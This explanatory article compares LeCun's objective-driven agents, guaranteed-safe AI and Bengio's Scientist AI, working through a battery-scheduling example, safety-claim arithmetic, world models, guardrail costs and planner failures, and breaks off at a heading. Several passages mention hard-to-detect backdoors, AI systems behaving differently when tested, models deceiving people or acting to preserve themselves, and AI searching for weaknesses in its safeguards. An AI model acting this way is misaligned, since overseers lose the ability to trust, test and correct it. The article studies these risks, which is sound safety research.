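# Objective-driven agents, guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI compared

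## What are the three designs, and what counts as a guarantee?

Objective-driven agents, guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI are three research programmes for making advanced AI safe by design, instead of correcting its behaviour afterwards. Yann LeCun set out the first in 2022, David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors described the second in 2024, and a group led by Yoshua Bengio proposed the third in 2025.

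All three designs respond to the large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Developers first train a neural network to continue human writing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, which amounts to imitation. They then ask people to judge the network's answers and train it further to make the preferred kind more likely. The three groups object to different things about this training method.

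Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) previewed a design by LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He proposed an agent that chooses its actions at run time by searching for those whose predicted results have the lowest cost, with part of that cost hardwired. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) said that language models cannot plan and "are not controllable". He supported this with a calculation. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at one in a thousand, a thousand-token answer would be correct only 37% of the time.

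The formula assumes that every token has the same, independent chance of error and that no later token can correct an earlier mistake. A model that checks and corrects its work violates the last assumption, so the formula is a poor guide to what language models can do. LeCun's complaint about control does not depend on the formula. Fine-tuning (further training that shapes a model's behavior) makes some outputs rarer but none impossible, and LeCun wants systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". PPC Land, a trade news site, reported that he repeated the complaint at New York University in September 2025. Three months later, Fortune (2025) reported that he was leaving Meta and raising money for Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), a company that would build AI around world models. AMI Labs now advertises systems that are "controllable and safe".

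Dalrymple, who works at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and his co-authors are concerned less with what language models can do than with the evidence developers offer for their safety. Developers test a model before release, partly by having red teams (people who try to provoke bad behaviour) attack it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) accepts that this finds faults, but argues that a red team's failure to find one does not quantify the remaining risk. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months before its release, and users got round its precautions within a day. Someone could even plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

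*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that testing can give a numerical estimate of risk. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in, the paper says, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. (That is a little generous, since the usual 95% upper limit after a million miles without a failure is about three failures per million.) But the estimate holds only for conditions like those of the test, and people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. If an AI system could recognise a test and behave differently during it, the estimate would be invalid. The paper therefore calls for a formal world model, a formal specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that issues a proof other people can check. It compares AI today with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed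 within a decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later cut failures to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because an AI system, unlike the load on a bridge, could search for weaknesses in its safeguards.

Bengio worries about what training puts into a model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Scientist AI, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave a formal argument for its safety. On their account, a network that learns to continue human writing may pick up human drives along with human knowledge. Human feedback then makes the problem worse by rewarding answers for their effect on the person judging them, and a familiar result is that models flatter users. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call the general problem implicit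 agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that the system's stated outputs may not reveal. They worry most about self-preservation, since staying in operation helps with almost any goal. They propose a predictor that estimates what is true and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its answers.

Bengio and colleagues cite a growing number of experiments in which models deceived people or acted to preserve themselves. Those experiments show the behaviour more clearly than its cause. The authors "posit" that implicit agency is the root, and say only that imitating human writing "plausibly" leads to imitating human drives.

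LeCun's and Bengio's diagnoses are hard to reconcile. LeCun denies that language models plan at all, while Bengio's group fears that these models are acquiring goals nobody gave them at the same time as companies turn them into agents that plan on their own. So LeCun deliberately builds an agent and tries to keep its objectives fixed, while Bengio tries to keep agency out of the trained core and confine any agency a task needs to code that people can audit.

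### A task and some terms

Suppose a town lets an AI decide, hour by hour, when its storage batteries charge and when they supply the grid. Whatever else the schedule achieves, the hospital must not lose power.

An agent observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how goal-directed and intelligent a system is and how much it can do. A scheduler that controls the battery switches therefore has more agency than one that prints a timetable for an engineer to approve, even if both run the same software.

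A world model is whatever a system uses to predict what follows from a state or an action. LeCun, quoted by Columbia Engineering, says its job is to predict the outcome of a series of actions. For the town, it might use the current charge, the weather forecast and a proposed schedule to predict the charge left at midnight. Engineers can write such a model by hand, learn it from data, or combine the two. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for enough detail to express the safety property in question and an explicit record of where the model is uncertain, but the model need not describe everything.

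A cost is a number that a system tries to keep low. Buying electricity at the evening peak raises a schedule's cost, and so does wearing out the batteries. A designer can add a large penalty for any schedule predicted to leave the hospital short of electricity. Because all of these are added into one total, a saving in one place can offset a loss in another unless the designer sets the numbers to prevent it.

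A specification, by contrast, is a formal statement of which behaviours or effects are acceptable, such as "over the next 24 hours, the supply reaching the hospital never falls below its demand". A schedule either satisfies that statement or violates it, or satisfies it with some probability if the world model is probabilistic. Cheap electricity cannot compensate for a shortfall at the hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy a specification completely, so that at some point nothing is left to optimise. An open-ended instruction to make the town's supply ever more reliable would fail this requirement, because the supply could always be made more reliable.

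The posterior is the term that matters most for Bengio's design. It is the set of probabilities that follow, by Bayes' rule, from a prior (the probabilities held before seeing the data) and the data. Say engineers start with a 10% probability that the hospital's backup line is faulty, and know that a faulty line produces a voltage dip on 80% of days, against 20% for a sound one. After one day with a dip, the probability of a fault is

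(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.31.

That answer is correct given the prior and the observation, but the line may still be sound. Bengio and colleagues call their predictor honest, meaning that it approximates the posterior and does not slant its answers to bring about a result. They acknowledge that an honest predictor can be wrong, for instance if the data are thin or the prior is bad.

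### What a safety claim has to contain

We can compare claims about such different machines by stating each in the form "under assumptions A, the probability of harm H is at most δ." A includes everything that must be true for the claim to hold, such as the demand forecast being accurate and the wiring being sound. H is a specific event, such as the hospital losing power in the coming year, and δ is a number between 0 and 1.

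People tend to look at δ first, but A usually deserves more attention. Suppose there is a probability η that the assumptions are false, and that nothing rules out the harm when they are. Then

P(H) = P(H | A) P(A) + P(H | not A) P(not A) ≤ δ + η.

If a proof puts the risk of a blackout at one in a million, but its world model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being wrong in some way that matters, the proof only supports putting the risk at roughly one in a hundred. A more elaborate proof about the same model would not improve on that.

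LeCun builds safety into the agent's objective through guardrail objectives, which he defines as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety" and applies to every state the agent predicts on the way to its goal. These terms specify what the agent optimises, but they come with no δ. Deriving one would require bounds on how often the world model mispredicts, the fixed cost fails to penalise a harmful state, and the search returns a poor plan. "Ensure" is a stronger word than the lecture justifies, although a design can clearly be worth having before anyone has calculated such a bound.

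Guaranteed-safe AI aims for a proof relative to a model. Dalrymple and colleagues define it as requiring a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies its specification with respect to the world model. Within the model, δ can be exactly zero, since a proof may cover every course of events that the model permits. The fidelity of the model is then part of A. Under the definition, the model should include all future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, err towards overstating them. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker results, such as a sound upper bound on the probability of failure or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computing power grows.

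The central theorem for the Scientist AI bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Training involves chance, so one recipe can yield many different predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, behind a filter that withholds risky answers, would raise the probability that the posterior assigns to H by more than a chosen amount compared with never answering. The theorem therefore does not directly bound the probability of the blackout. Anyone who wants that probability must also add the risk that remains when the predictor is not dangerous, and must trust the posterior's estimate of that risk. The bound is a product of two quantities, and Bengio and colleagues concede that neither can be computed directly in practice, so they cannot yet give the bound a numerical value.

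The camps behind these kinds of claim overlap. Bengio is the third author of the 2024 guaranteed-safe paper, which lists a work of his from the same year among the central examples of its family, beside proposals by Dalrymple, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others. The paper's definition can include his approach because it admits guarantees that hold only in the limit, and in 2025 Bengio and colleagues promised a guarantee that strengthens as computing power increases. The 2026 theorem fits the family less well. Dalrymple and colleagues do not mind how developers made the AI at the core of a system, provided the verifier can establish that the AI or its output meets the specification. They would accept a battery schedule from a model trained by imitation and human approval if the verifier could prove that the schedule met the specification. Bengio's argument instead depends on how developers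 trained the predictor, and it is meant to justify confidence in the predictor without a separate proof for each answer.

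## How does an objective-driven agent choose its actions?

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes the parts an objective-driven agent would need to find actions that keep its cost function low. LeCun said that others had already proposed almost all of the ideas and that he was proposing a way to fit them together. Nobody had built the whole agent, and he expected that doing so would probably take many years.

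### The parts

Suppose the town from the previous section gives an agent of this kind control of its batteries. A perception module converts meter readings and weather reports into a representation, a list of numbers that stands for the current state of the grid. The world model takes that representation and a proposed action, such as discharging a battery for an hour, and predicts the next representation. A cost module assigns each state a single number, its cost, and an actor searches for actions that keep the cost low. A short-term memory stores states and their costs. A configurator adjusts the other modules to the task, so the same world model can be used on an ordinary evening and during a substation repair.

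| Module | What it does | Learned or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns sensor readings into a representation | Learned |
| World model | Predicts the next representation, given an action | Learned |
| Cost: intrinsic terms | Score a state by hardwired rules | Fixed |
| Cost: critic | Predicts later values of the intrinsic cost | Learned |
| Actor | Searches for cheap action sequences; also holds a fast policy | Search procedure chosen by the designer; policy learned |
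| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | Contents change as the agent runs |
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for a task | Meant to be learned, by a method LeCun leaves open |

In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost is the only part that must not be trained or modified from outside, because an agent able to change it could drift towards bad behaviour. Its terms cover much more than safety. His examples for a robot include low power reserves, standing up, curiosity and human company. Meta AI also listed the violation of hard-coded behavioural constraints. LeCun's paper mentions safety guardrails only in passing, as terms inside the intrinsic cost. The next section discusses whether a fixed term can protect anyone when almost everything around it is learned.

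### Energy, prediction and collapse

LeCun regards the world model as the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades, largely because the world rarely has just one plausible future. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) explains that a network trained to predict a single image learns to output the average of all the possible images, which is a blur. Language models avoid this problem by assigning a probability to every token in a finite vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible frame of video.

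LeCun's alternative is an energy-based model. It takes an observation x and a possible continuation y and returns a number F(x, y), the energy, which is low if the two fit together and high if they do not. Inference means searching for the continuation with the lowest energy:

y* = argmin F(x, y), taken over all y.

Several continuations can have low energy. If x is a video of a car approaching a fork in the road, a clip of the car going left and a clip of it going right should both have low energy.

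An energy is not a probability. Converting energies to probabilities requires exponentiating the negative energies and dividing by the total over every possible y, which takes far too much computation for something like video. Dawid and LeCun acknowledge that without this step, uncertainty is harder to interpret, and that combining energies from two separately trained models is not straightforward because their units are arbitrary. A low energy therefore does not supply the δ that a safety claim needs.

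For the world model, LeCun proposes a particular kind of energy-based model, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, an encoder, turns x into a representation s_x, and another turns y into s_y. A predictor tries to get from s_x to s_y with the help of a latent variable z, which stands for whatever the observation does not reveal (at the fork, whether the car goes left or right). The energy is the distance D between the predicted and the observed representation, for whichever z fits best:

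F(x, y) = min D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z)), taken over all z.

A JEPA doesn't have to generate the next video frame, so its encoders can discard the trees by the road and keep the position and speed of the car. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview with LeCun and Manyika, LeCun compares this with the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using the positions of its molecules. In the town, the encoders would ideally discard the noise in the meters and keep the charge in the batteries. But what they keep depends on training, which favours what is predictable. To make them more likely to keep relevant information, LeCun suggests training extra outputs to recover variables that designers already know to be relevant.

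Giving the encoders this freedom creates a problem, because the easiest representation to predict is one that never changes. If training only reduces prediction error, both encoders can learn to output the same constant for every input. Every prediction is then perfect and the energy is zero for every pair, so the energy can't be used to distinguish a plausible future from an absurd one. Researchers call this collapse. The latent variable z can also cause it. If z can hold as many numbers as s_y, the predictor can ignore s_x and copy z, and then for any outcome there is a value of z that matches it.

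One remedy, contrastive training, also uses mismatched pairs, such as this afternoon's weather with the electricity demand from a different week. It raises the energy of these pairs above that of the true pairs by some margin. LeCun argues against relying on this because, in the worst case, the number of mismatched pairs needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. He prefers regularised training, which adds terms that limit how much of the space can have low energy. For a JEPA, training aims to make s_x and s_y as informative as possible about x and y, make s_y easy to predict from s_x, and keep the information in z to a minimum.

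VICReg, a 2021 method, makes the requirement for informative representations computable. Over a batch of examples, it penalises components whose standard deviation falls below a threshold, which discourages them from becoming constant. It also pushes the covariance between components towards zero, so that they do not all encode the same information. Designers can make z discrete, sparse, noisy or low-dimensional. If z can take only K values, at most K representations have zero energy for a given x.

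Zero covariance is weaker than independence. If a number r varies symmetrically around zero, r and r² have zero covariance even though r completely determines r². Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026) object more generally, in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, that VICReg in effect raises an upper bound on the entropy of the representations (a measure of how varied they are), which does not guarantee that the entropy itself rises. They favour SIGReg, a 2025 method by Balestriero and LeCun that pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction. Their proof assumes that training produces that distribution, and they leave experiments to later work.

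### What a state costs

LeCun uses the word energy for the agent's cost as well, since the agent looks for actions that lower it. The cost of a state s is

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s),

where each ICᵢ is a fixed intrinsic term, each TCⱼ is a trained critic term, and uᵢ and vⱼ are weights.

An intrinsic term scores the state it receives and nothing later. A half-empty battery at six in the evening may cost nothing by itself, even if it makes a shortage at midnight likely. The critic is there to supply the foresight. The memory stores states with their times and intrinsic costs, and training takes a stored state s_τ together with the intrinsic cost k steps later and reduces the squared error

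(IC(s_{τ+k}) − TC(s_τ))².

After enough cold evenings, the critic will assign a high cost to a battery that is half empty at six, so the agent doesn't have to run the world model all the way to midnight. The states stored in memory can be real or imagined. But if neither the town nor the world model has ever produced a certain kind of blackout, the critic has no stored example of it and must extrapolate.

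The configurator sets the weight of each cost term, so that the agent can concentrate on different subgoals at different times. A guardrail cost with a weight of zero has no effect, even if the term itself is immutable. LeCun saw part of this problem. He thought that simple reweighting might be appropriate for the intrinsic terms, but warned that anything more complex could make them hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". A designer would presumably also want to set a minimum weight for each guardrail.

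### Planning

Starting from the current state s[0], the world model predicts each state from the one before it and the proposed action:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).

The actor then looks for the sequence of actions a[0], …, a[T−1] that has the lowest total cost,

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).

Guardrail costs are part of C, so the agent counts them at every predicted state. For example, suppose the town's battery holds 3 megawatt-hours (MWh) and the hospital needs a reserve of 2 MWh. In each of the next three hours, the agent can sell 1 MWh, hold, or buy 1 MWh, and the prices per MWh are £200, £300 and £50. Income counts as negative cost, and the guardrail adds 1,000 to the cost for each hour that ends with less than 2 MWh in the battery.

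| Plan | Predicted charge (MWh) | Trading cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell, sell, buy | 2, 1, 2 | −450 | 1,000 | 550 |
| Sell, hold, hold | 2, 2, 2 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Hold, sell, hold | 3, 2, 2 | −300 | 0 | −300 |

Of all 27 possible plans, "hold, sell, hold" has the lowest cost. If the guardrail applied only to the final state, the agent would choose "sell, sell, buy" at a cost of −450, because the battery ends back at its reserve. But before then, its charge would have fallen to half of what the hospital needs. Summing the guardrail cost over all the predicted states catches this dip, though it would miss one that began and ended between two predictions.

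The agent carries out only the first action, or the first few, then observes the result and plans again. Suppose it holds for an hour and the meters then show 2.5 MWh instead of the predicted 3. Selling would now leave 1.5 MWh, so the agent plans to keep holding. Replanning corrects an error if the sensors reveal it before it does damage. It helps less when an action's harm is immediate or irreversible.

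Control engineers call this procedure model-predictive control, and LeCun traces its use of predictive models to the 1950s. His main change is to have the agent learn its world model. He writes that the agent also learns the cost function, while Dawid and LeCun describe the cost as known. Each description fits part of the cost module, since the critic learns from experience and the designer writes the intrinsic terms.

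LeCun wants every module to be differentiable so that the actor can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost (the gradient), and repeatedly adjust the actions to lower it. This may fail when the choices are discrete, such as selling, holding or buying, or when the cost changes abruptly. In those cases he suggests dynamic programming, tree search or other methods that need no gradient. One might want a guardrail to raise the cost abruptly, so the choice of search method has some bearing on safety.

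Some systems built on language models also search, by generating many candidate answers and using a second network to pick the best. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun acknowledges this but calls it a very primitive form of the search he has in mind, which would be over abstract representations rather than strings of tokens.

So far the world model has returned a single next state for each action. In the full design, the agent samples different values of the latent variable and gets a different future from each. The actor can then minimise the average cost, or combine the average with the variance to avoid risky plans. The number of futures grows quickly. With two possibilities an hour, a single day has 2²⁴ possible futures, nearly 17 million, so the agent has to prune. A rare failure of the hospital's backup line could easily be among the futures it drops.

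Planning over long periods requires several stacked JEPAs. The upper levels predict coarser states further ahead, and their "actions" are conditions for the level below to meet. For example, an upper level might require full batteries by five o'clock, and a lower level would then plan the hourly schedule. In 2022 LeCun called hierarchical planning a largely unsolved problem. He also left open how the configurator would learn to break a task into subgoals, and described it as the most mysterious part of the proposal.

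Planning is slow, so LeCun gives the agent a second way to act. A policy network maps the current state directly to an action, without using the world model or the cost. The agent can train this network to reproduce actions that it found earlier by planning. In this mode, the agent does not check an action's predicted result against any guardrail cost before taking it. The only protection is whatever the network learned from the plans it copied, which looks much like the fine-tuning that LeCun objects to in language models.

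### What researchers have built

V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot-control system (Assran and colleagues, 2025), implements the central loop. It builds on a JEPA for video with about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The developers froze that network and trained an additional 300-million-parameter predictor that takes actions into account. *Qantara* (Rakhimov, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system plans. A user supplies an image of the desired result, and the system searches for actions whose predicted outcome is close to that image in representation space. It uses the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones near those, and repeats. After acting, it plans again, as in model-predictive control.

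Rakhimov and colleagues at the company T-Tech built a much smaller planner, also called Qantara, with about 21 million parameters. They trained it on recorded images and actions, without rewards or task labels, and used SIGReg to prevent collapse. They compared it with three other JEPA planners (PLDM, DINO-WM and LeWM) on four simulated tasks: pushing a block into position (Push-T), moving between two rooms, picking up and placing a cube, and steering a jointed arm to a target (Reacher).

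| Planner | Push-T | Two-Room | Cube | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM, retrained | 72.4% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 55.1% |
| DINO-WM, published figures | 74.0% | 100.0% | 86.0% | 79.0% |
| LeWM, published figures | 96.0% | 87.0% | 74.0% | 86.0% |
| LeWM, retrained | 92.3% | 89.9% | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| Qantara | 90.1% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 80.9% |

LeWM's developers produced the published figures in the table. Rakhimov and colleagues obtained the rest, averaging each over 750 attempts. Qantara's lead on the cube task looks solid, since DINO-WM reached only 80.0% when Rakhimov's team retrained it. Qantara's lead over the retrained LeWM on Reacher does not look solid, because with twice as much training LeWM rose to 80.0% while Qantara stayed at about the same level.

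Qantara can also act without planning, either by imitating the actions in its training data or by predicting the next state and working out which action would lead there. Comparing these two methods with planning gives a rough test of whether planning helps. On Reacher, where the training data came from random movements, neither method did better than random, while planning with the same trained network succeeded about four times in five. This gives some support to LeCun's claim that an agent with a world model can do things its training data never demonstrated, but the comparison is not clean because only the planner received the goal image.

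When the data came from competent behaviour, the shortcuts succeeded 82–83% of the time on Push-T and 71–73% on the cube. They needed between a fifteenth and a sixty-fifth of the computation. A developer who needs fast reactions would have good reason to use them, but doing so would remove the step at which a guardrail cost could act.

Qantara has no guardrail cost at present. Its planner minimises

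‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²,

the squared distance between the representation predicted for the final step, ẑ_H, and the representation of the goal, z_g. It takes this cost from LeWM. Rakhimov and colleagues describe PLDM, DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC as minimising a distance to a goal too. PLDM also has a cost for disagreement among several predictors, according to Arnez and Gomez-Villa. Such a term concerns how far the planner can rely on a prediction, and a confidently predicted disaster would not trigger it. None of these descriptions includes a hardwired cost for harm, so the success rates show whether a planner reaches its goal and leave LeCun's safety proposal untested.

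Qantara's cost depends only on the final state, so it resembles the version of the battery problem in which "sell, sell, buy" wins. Adding the intermediate states to the sum would be easy because the planner already predicts them. It would be much harder to write a fixed function that recognises a dangerous state from a list of numbers whose meaning was determined by training.

LeCun, now Executive Chairman of AMI Labs, says in LeCun and Manyika that he is devoting all of his efforts to systems that find abstract representations and make predictions within them. He still thinks the field needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" before machines have the kind of intelligence seen in animals and humans. Qantara shows that groups outside his company are also pursuing the approach. So far they have mostly demonstrated perception, prediction and search. Researchers working on these planners have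 focused much less on the hardwired intrinsic cost, on which the safety of the 2022 design depends, than on the world model.

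## Does a hardwired cost keep the agent safe when its inputs are learned?

LeCun expects an objective-driven agent to be safe because of how it chooses actions. In an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said that such an agent "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails", and called the design "safe by construction". He said that a prompt is a weak way to specify what a language model should do, because its effect depends on the model's training. An objective-driven agent recalculates its guardrail costs whenever it compares plans. A user might mislead the agent about the world but cannot remove a term from its cost function by prompting it, and further training does not change the hardwired terms. This is an advantage over fine-tuning, at least while the agent is planning and not using its fast policy.

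Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, reported a related proposal from Geoffrey Hinton. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own approach. LeCun's guardrails would include submission to humans, empathy, and many low-level rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He compared them to the instincts evolution hardwired into animals, such as the drive to care for offspring.

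The comparison with instinct also suggests that a hardwired cost can go wrong, because it responds to whatever representation it receives. An instinct responds to a cue even when the thing the cue usually indicates is absent, as when artificial sweetener satisfies a taste for sugar. LeCun acknowledged in the interview that designing the guardrails is "not a solved problem", though he did not think it infeasible.

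### What the fixed term reads

The guardrail that keeps 2 MWh in the town's battery for the hospital could read a meter to check the current charge. For the charge at midnight, it has only the world model's prediction, a list of numbers. If the first number tracks the charge and the second tracks the temperature, engineers could hardwire a penalty that applies when the first number falls too low, but the agent would continue to learn afterwards.

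Training a JEPA does not fix what each number in its representation means. SIGReg, for example, favours representations with equal spread in every direction, so rotating all of them by a quarter turn does not change its penalty. The rotation also preserves distances, so once the predictor adjusts, its errors are as small as before. But the first number now tracks the temperature, so the guardrail no longer protects the hospital, even though it is still the same function. Real training would probably change the representation more gradually, which might make the problem harder to notice.

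Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this difficulty in the discussion of *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), his critique of LeCun's paper. One commenter replied that "immutable" can mean learning very slowly. Developers could also keep the world model's upper levels nearly fixed, and update them together with the intrinsic cost between versions, perhaps no more than once in five years. This would keep the two consistent, but the agent would lose much of the learning that LeCun wants. If developers retrain the guardrail more often, it is no longer hardwired in any useful sense.

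Even a frozen representation may lack the information that a guardrail needs. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter, which overrides the robot's usual controller when it predicts danger, had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. Over 20 trials, a filter using an ordinary camera failed 85% of the time, while one that also had an infrared camera never failed.

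The problem would have been hard to see from a standard accuracy score. A simple classifier using the ordinary camera's representation correctly sorted 87% of the test images into safe and unsafe. But most of the images were safe, and when Kim and colleagues gave the two classes equal weight, the score fell to 63%, compared with 98% with infrared. In a second experiment, the arm tipped an opaque bottle of rice. The camera-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, the model made this mistake once in 50 trials.

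Kim and colleagues improved safety by training with the extra sensor, even when the robot later had only the ordinary camera, though the robot became more cautious. Their danger classifiers were learned, so the experiments do not directly test a hardwired cost, but a hardwired cost also could not recover information that the representation lacks. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, good task performance may not reveal this missing information, because two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe.

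### Penalties and constraints

"Subject to the guardrails" implies constraints, which exclude some plans altogether. The formula in LeCun's 2022 paper instead adds the guardrail costs to all the others. Suppose each violation adds 10. The agent then prefers a plan with a task cost of 0 and one violation, which totals 10, to a safe plan with a task cost of 12. With a penalty of 13 it would choose that safe plan, but it would still reject a safe plan with a task cost of 14. The penalty has to exceed the most that a violation could reduce the task cost. Designers can find such a penalty if task costs have a known limit, but for an open-ended objective there may be none.

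LeCun's preference for differentiable costs makes this worse. Suppose that every MWh taken from the hospital's reserve saves 12, and that designers choose a smooth penalty of 10v² for a shortfall of v MWh. The agent then minimises

10v² − 12v,

and the best shortfall is 0.6 MWh. Making the penalty a hundred times larger reduces the shortfall to 0.006 MWh but never to zero, because the smooth penalty charges almost nothing for the first tiny violation.

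A hard constraint changes the problem to

minimise T(a), subject to g(s[t]) ≤ 0 for every predicted state s[t],

where T is the task cost of the plan a, and g is positive whenever a state violates the guardrail. The agent now chooses the safe plan at 12, however much the other plan would save. The designer must also decide what happens when no plan qualifies, for instance after a storm has already drained the batteries. And if the world model gives every plan some small chance of a violation, the designer has to choose how large a chance to accept.

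*JEPA-Shield* (2026) combines a learned world model with explicit checks of physical constraints, and reports no violations in 288 trials on parking tasks. It concludes that useful prediction and reliable evaluation of constraints are separate requirements, and that a world model meets only the first. The result is encouraging, but 288 trials without a violation are still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. Parking also suits this method because engineers can write down what a collision is, whereas they have no comparable formula for empathy.

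### Searching among mistaken predictions

A hard constraint still applies to predicted states, and search makes errors in those predictions more dangerous. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 equally dangerous plans, and its estimate of each plan's danger has an independent Gaussian error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The lowest estimate will on average be about 3.2σ below the true danger. With a million plans, the gap grows to about 4.9σ.

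Now add a constraint that rejects any plan whose estimated danger is above a limit, and put that limit 3σ below the plans' true danger. A single plan has a 0.135% chance of getting through by mistake. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74%.

If that plan also looks cheapest, the agent will choose it.

Similar plans usually have similar errors, so 1,000 real plans give fewer than 1,000 independent chances of a mistake. But a planner concentrates its search on plans that have scored well so far, including those that scored well because of an error.

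Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect on three publicly released world models, including DINO-WM and LeWM. In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door to reach a goal in another room. The planner uses the same cross-entropy method as V-JEPA 2-AC, with 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds. They carried out the planner's current plan after every round. The plans from round 11 solved 56% of the 148 problems, but those from round 30 solved only 39%, even though the predicted cost kept falling. After 60 rounds, the plans solved 28%.

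In seven of the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%, so longer search does not always do much damage.

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the recorded positions it moved only one. The model learned both rates, and its error on validation data looked normal. The planner then chose overly large actions that the model predicted would reach the goal. Inspecting the predicted states did not help much, because they looked realistic whether or not the plan worked. Scores designed to detect unusual predictions reached at most 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

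| Remedy on Wall | Problems solved by the final plan |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep every action within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search at its best round | 56% |
| Penalise disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Correct the position data and fine-tune the model | 82% |

The round-trip check uses a small network to estimate the total action needed to get from one predicted state to the next. The planner penalises plans whose actions do not match that estimate. This did better than penalising disagreement between predictors, presumably because predictors trained on the same faulty data tend to make the same mistakes. But when Tian and colleagues doubled the number of rounds, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%. In one of the combinations that had not needed repair, the check lowered success from 67% to 52%.

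These figures measure whether the agent reached its goal, not whether it caused harm, but a guardrail cost that uses the same predictions would be open to the same errors. Replanning hides some of these errors. When allowed a second plan, with each search limited to 10 rounds, the unmodified planner solved 88% of the Wall problems.

### What the critic has not seen

The agent depends on the trained critic to estimate costs beyond the end of its plan. Suppose a half-empty battery at six o'clock leads to a blackout on 1% of evenings, and that a blackout costs 1,000. Training with squared error pushes the critic towards the average cost, which is 10. But if the training data contains only 100 such evenings, there is a 37% chance that none has a blackout, and the critic then learns a cost of zero. Simulated blackouts could supply the missing examples, as long as the world model simulates them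 correctly.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a case in which a hardwired cost does not keep the agent safe. The world model learned from images of a simulated car, but its training data did not include the car entering a particular forbidden region. For a path into that region, the model predicted that the car would suddenly reappear somewhere safe. A critic trained on predictions like this would rate the path as safe.

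One remedy, UNISafe, trains several predictors and treats strong disagreement among them as a kind of failure the robot must avoid. In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one, from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Safety filter | Success without failure | Failure | Out of time | Controller overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
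| Avoids known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The controller was trained with a penalty for failures, but without a filter it still failed 41% of the time. UNISafe halved that rate but took over far more often. Seo and colleagues set its disagreement threshold with a statistical method that limits false alarms in familiar situations. The method does not limit how many dangers the filter misses, and Seo and colleagues offer no guarantee for the whole system. They also warn that predictions can be wrong in familiar situations, as happened on Wall.

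*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that keeps estimating the world model's error while the robot operates and prepares for the worst future consistent with that estimate. Its developers report better safety than existing methods in simulation and on real robots.

### Byrnes's objection and Vendrov's assessment

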